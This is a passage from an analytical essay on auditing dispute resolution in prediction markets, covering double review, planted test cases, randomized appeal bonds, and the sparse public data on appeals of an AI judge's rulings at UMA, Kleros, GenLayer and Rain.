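The experts' own mistakes also matter more here. If 1% of outcomes are wrong and a reviewer errs in 5% of cases, she will mark about 5.9% of outcomes as wrong, and most of those will actually be correct. The operator can avoid most of these errors by having two reviewers work separately and counting only the cases that both mark as wrong. The figure then falls to about 1.2%, provided that the reviewers don't make the same mistakes. Reviewing 300 cases twice would cost about $3,900.

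### Planted cases and varied bonds

An operator can test the voters directly by giving them cases with known answers. A small number is enough to recognise a very bad panel. With 20 such cases, a panel with a 10% error rate has about a 99% chance of making five or fewer mistakes, while a panel that decides by coin flip has about a 2% chance.

Planted cases can also measure how much voters defer to the AI, which the reversal rate can't. The operator gives the same file to two panels, but tells one that Lex ruled Yes and the other that it ruled No. If the panels often reach opposite answers, each matching the ruling it saw, the voters are following the AI. Two panels that see the same ruling will also disagree sometimes, so the operator needs some of those pairs for comparison.

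Voters may treat a planted case differently if they can tell that no real market exists. The alternative is to send them a few randomly chosen real rulings that nobody appealed. These cases involve real markets, but the winners have to wait for the vote, and the market's terms must state in advance whether the result counts.

The operator could test whether the bond prevents errors from being appealed by varying it at random between otherwise similar markets. For example, half of the markets could keep a $20 bond while the other half have a $5 bond. If the $5 bond doubles the number of appeals and the voters overturn the same share of them, the $20 bond was probably keeping out as many good appeals as it let in. If nearly all the extra appeals fail, the $20 bond was mostly deterring weak ones. This test works only if the voters are reasonably accurate, since voters who decided at random would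 overturn about half of the appeals whatever the bond.

### What operators could publish, and what they do

For each tier, an operator could publish the number of cases, the results by type of question, the time to a decision, and the bonds, fees and voter pay. Averages can mislead. Suppose markets that end with Lex's ruling pay out after two hours and appealed ones after 74. At the appeal rate in the earlier example, the average wait is about eight hours, which hardly any trader experiences.

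The cost of appeals is easier to judge per error prevented. In the same example, the good panel hears 875 appeals and reduces the number of wrong outcomes by about 312. With nine voters per appeal at $6.50 each, preventing one error costs roughly $164 and requires almost three markets to wait for a vote. That is worth paying for a market like Ana and Ben's, with $400 at stake, but not for one with $50.

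UMA comes closest to providing this information. It publishes its past votes, so Liu and colleagues could classify 3,323 of them. But the records don't include what voters spend on checking a case, so they had to assume average costs of $0.20, $1 or $4 per voter in their simulation. The reward needed to settle 99% of the markets ranged from about $20 to $480 depending on that assumption. UMA also has no AI judge, so its votes can't show how often people overturn one.

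Kleros advertises more than 2,500 resolved cases, decisions within days, no escalations to courts or regulators, and rulings that organisations have always honoured. This suggests that customers accept the decisions, but they might do so because the decisions are right or because the sums are too small to fight over. In 2020, *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* noted that nobody had studied Kleros's error rate, so the claim that its jurors converge on the truth remained a conjecture. No later estimate of the error rate is easy to find.

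GenLayer's experience is too recent to help much. According to Stakely's *GenLayer launches Bradbury, its new testnet for testing AI within blockchain consensus* (2026), it moved to a new test network called Bradbury in March 2026, so any appeals there would have been trials. GenLayer's description of its appeals process covers the steps but not how often people have appealed or won.

Figures for Rain are the hardest to find, including basic ones such as how many of Lex's rulings people have appealed. An outsider could probably get the counts from Arbitrum, where each market's contract records whether the market was disputed or appealed. But somebody would still have to read each market's rules and check the evidence to learn how many of those markets paid the wrong side.
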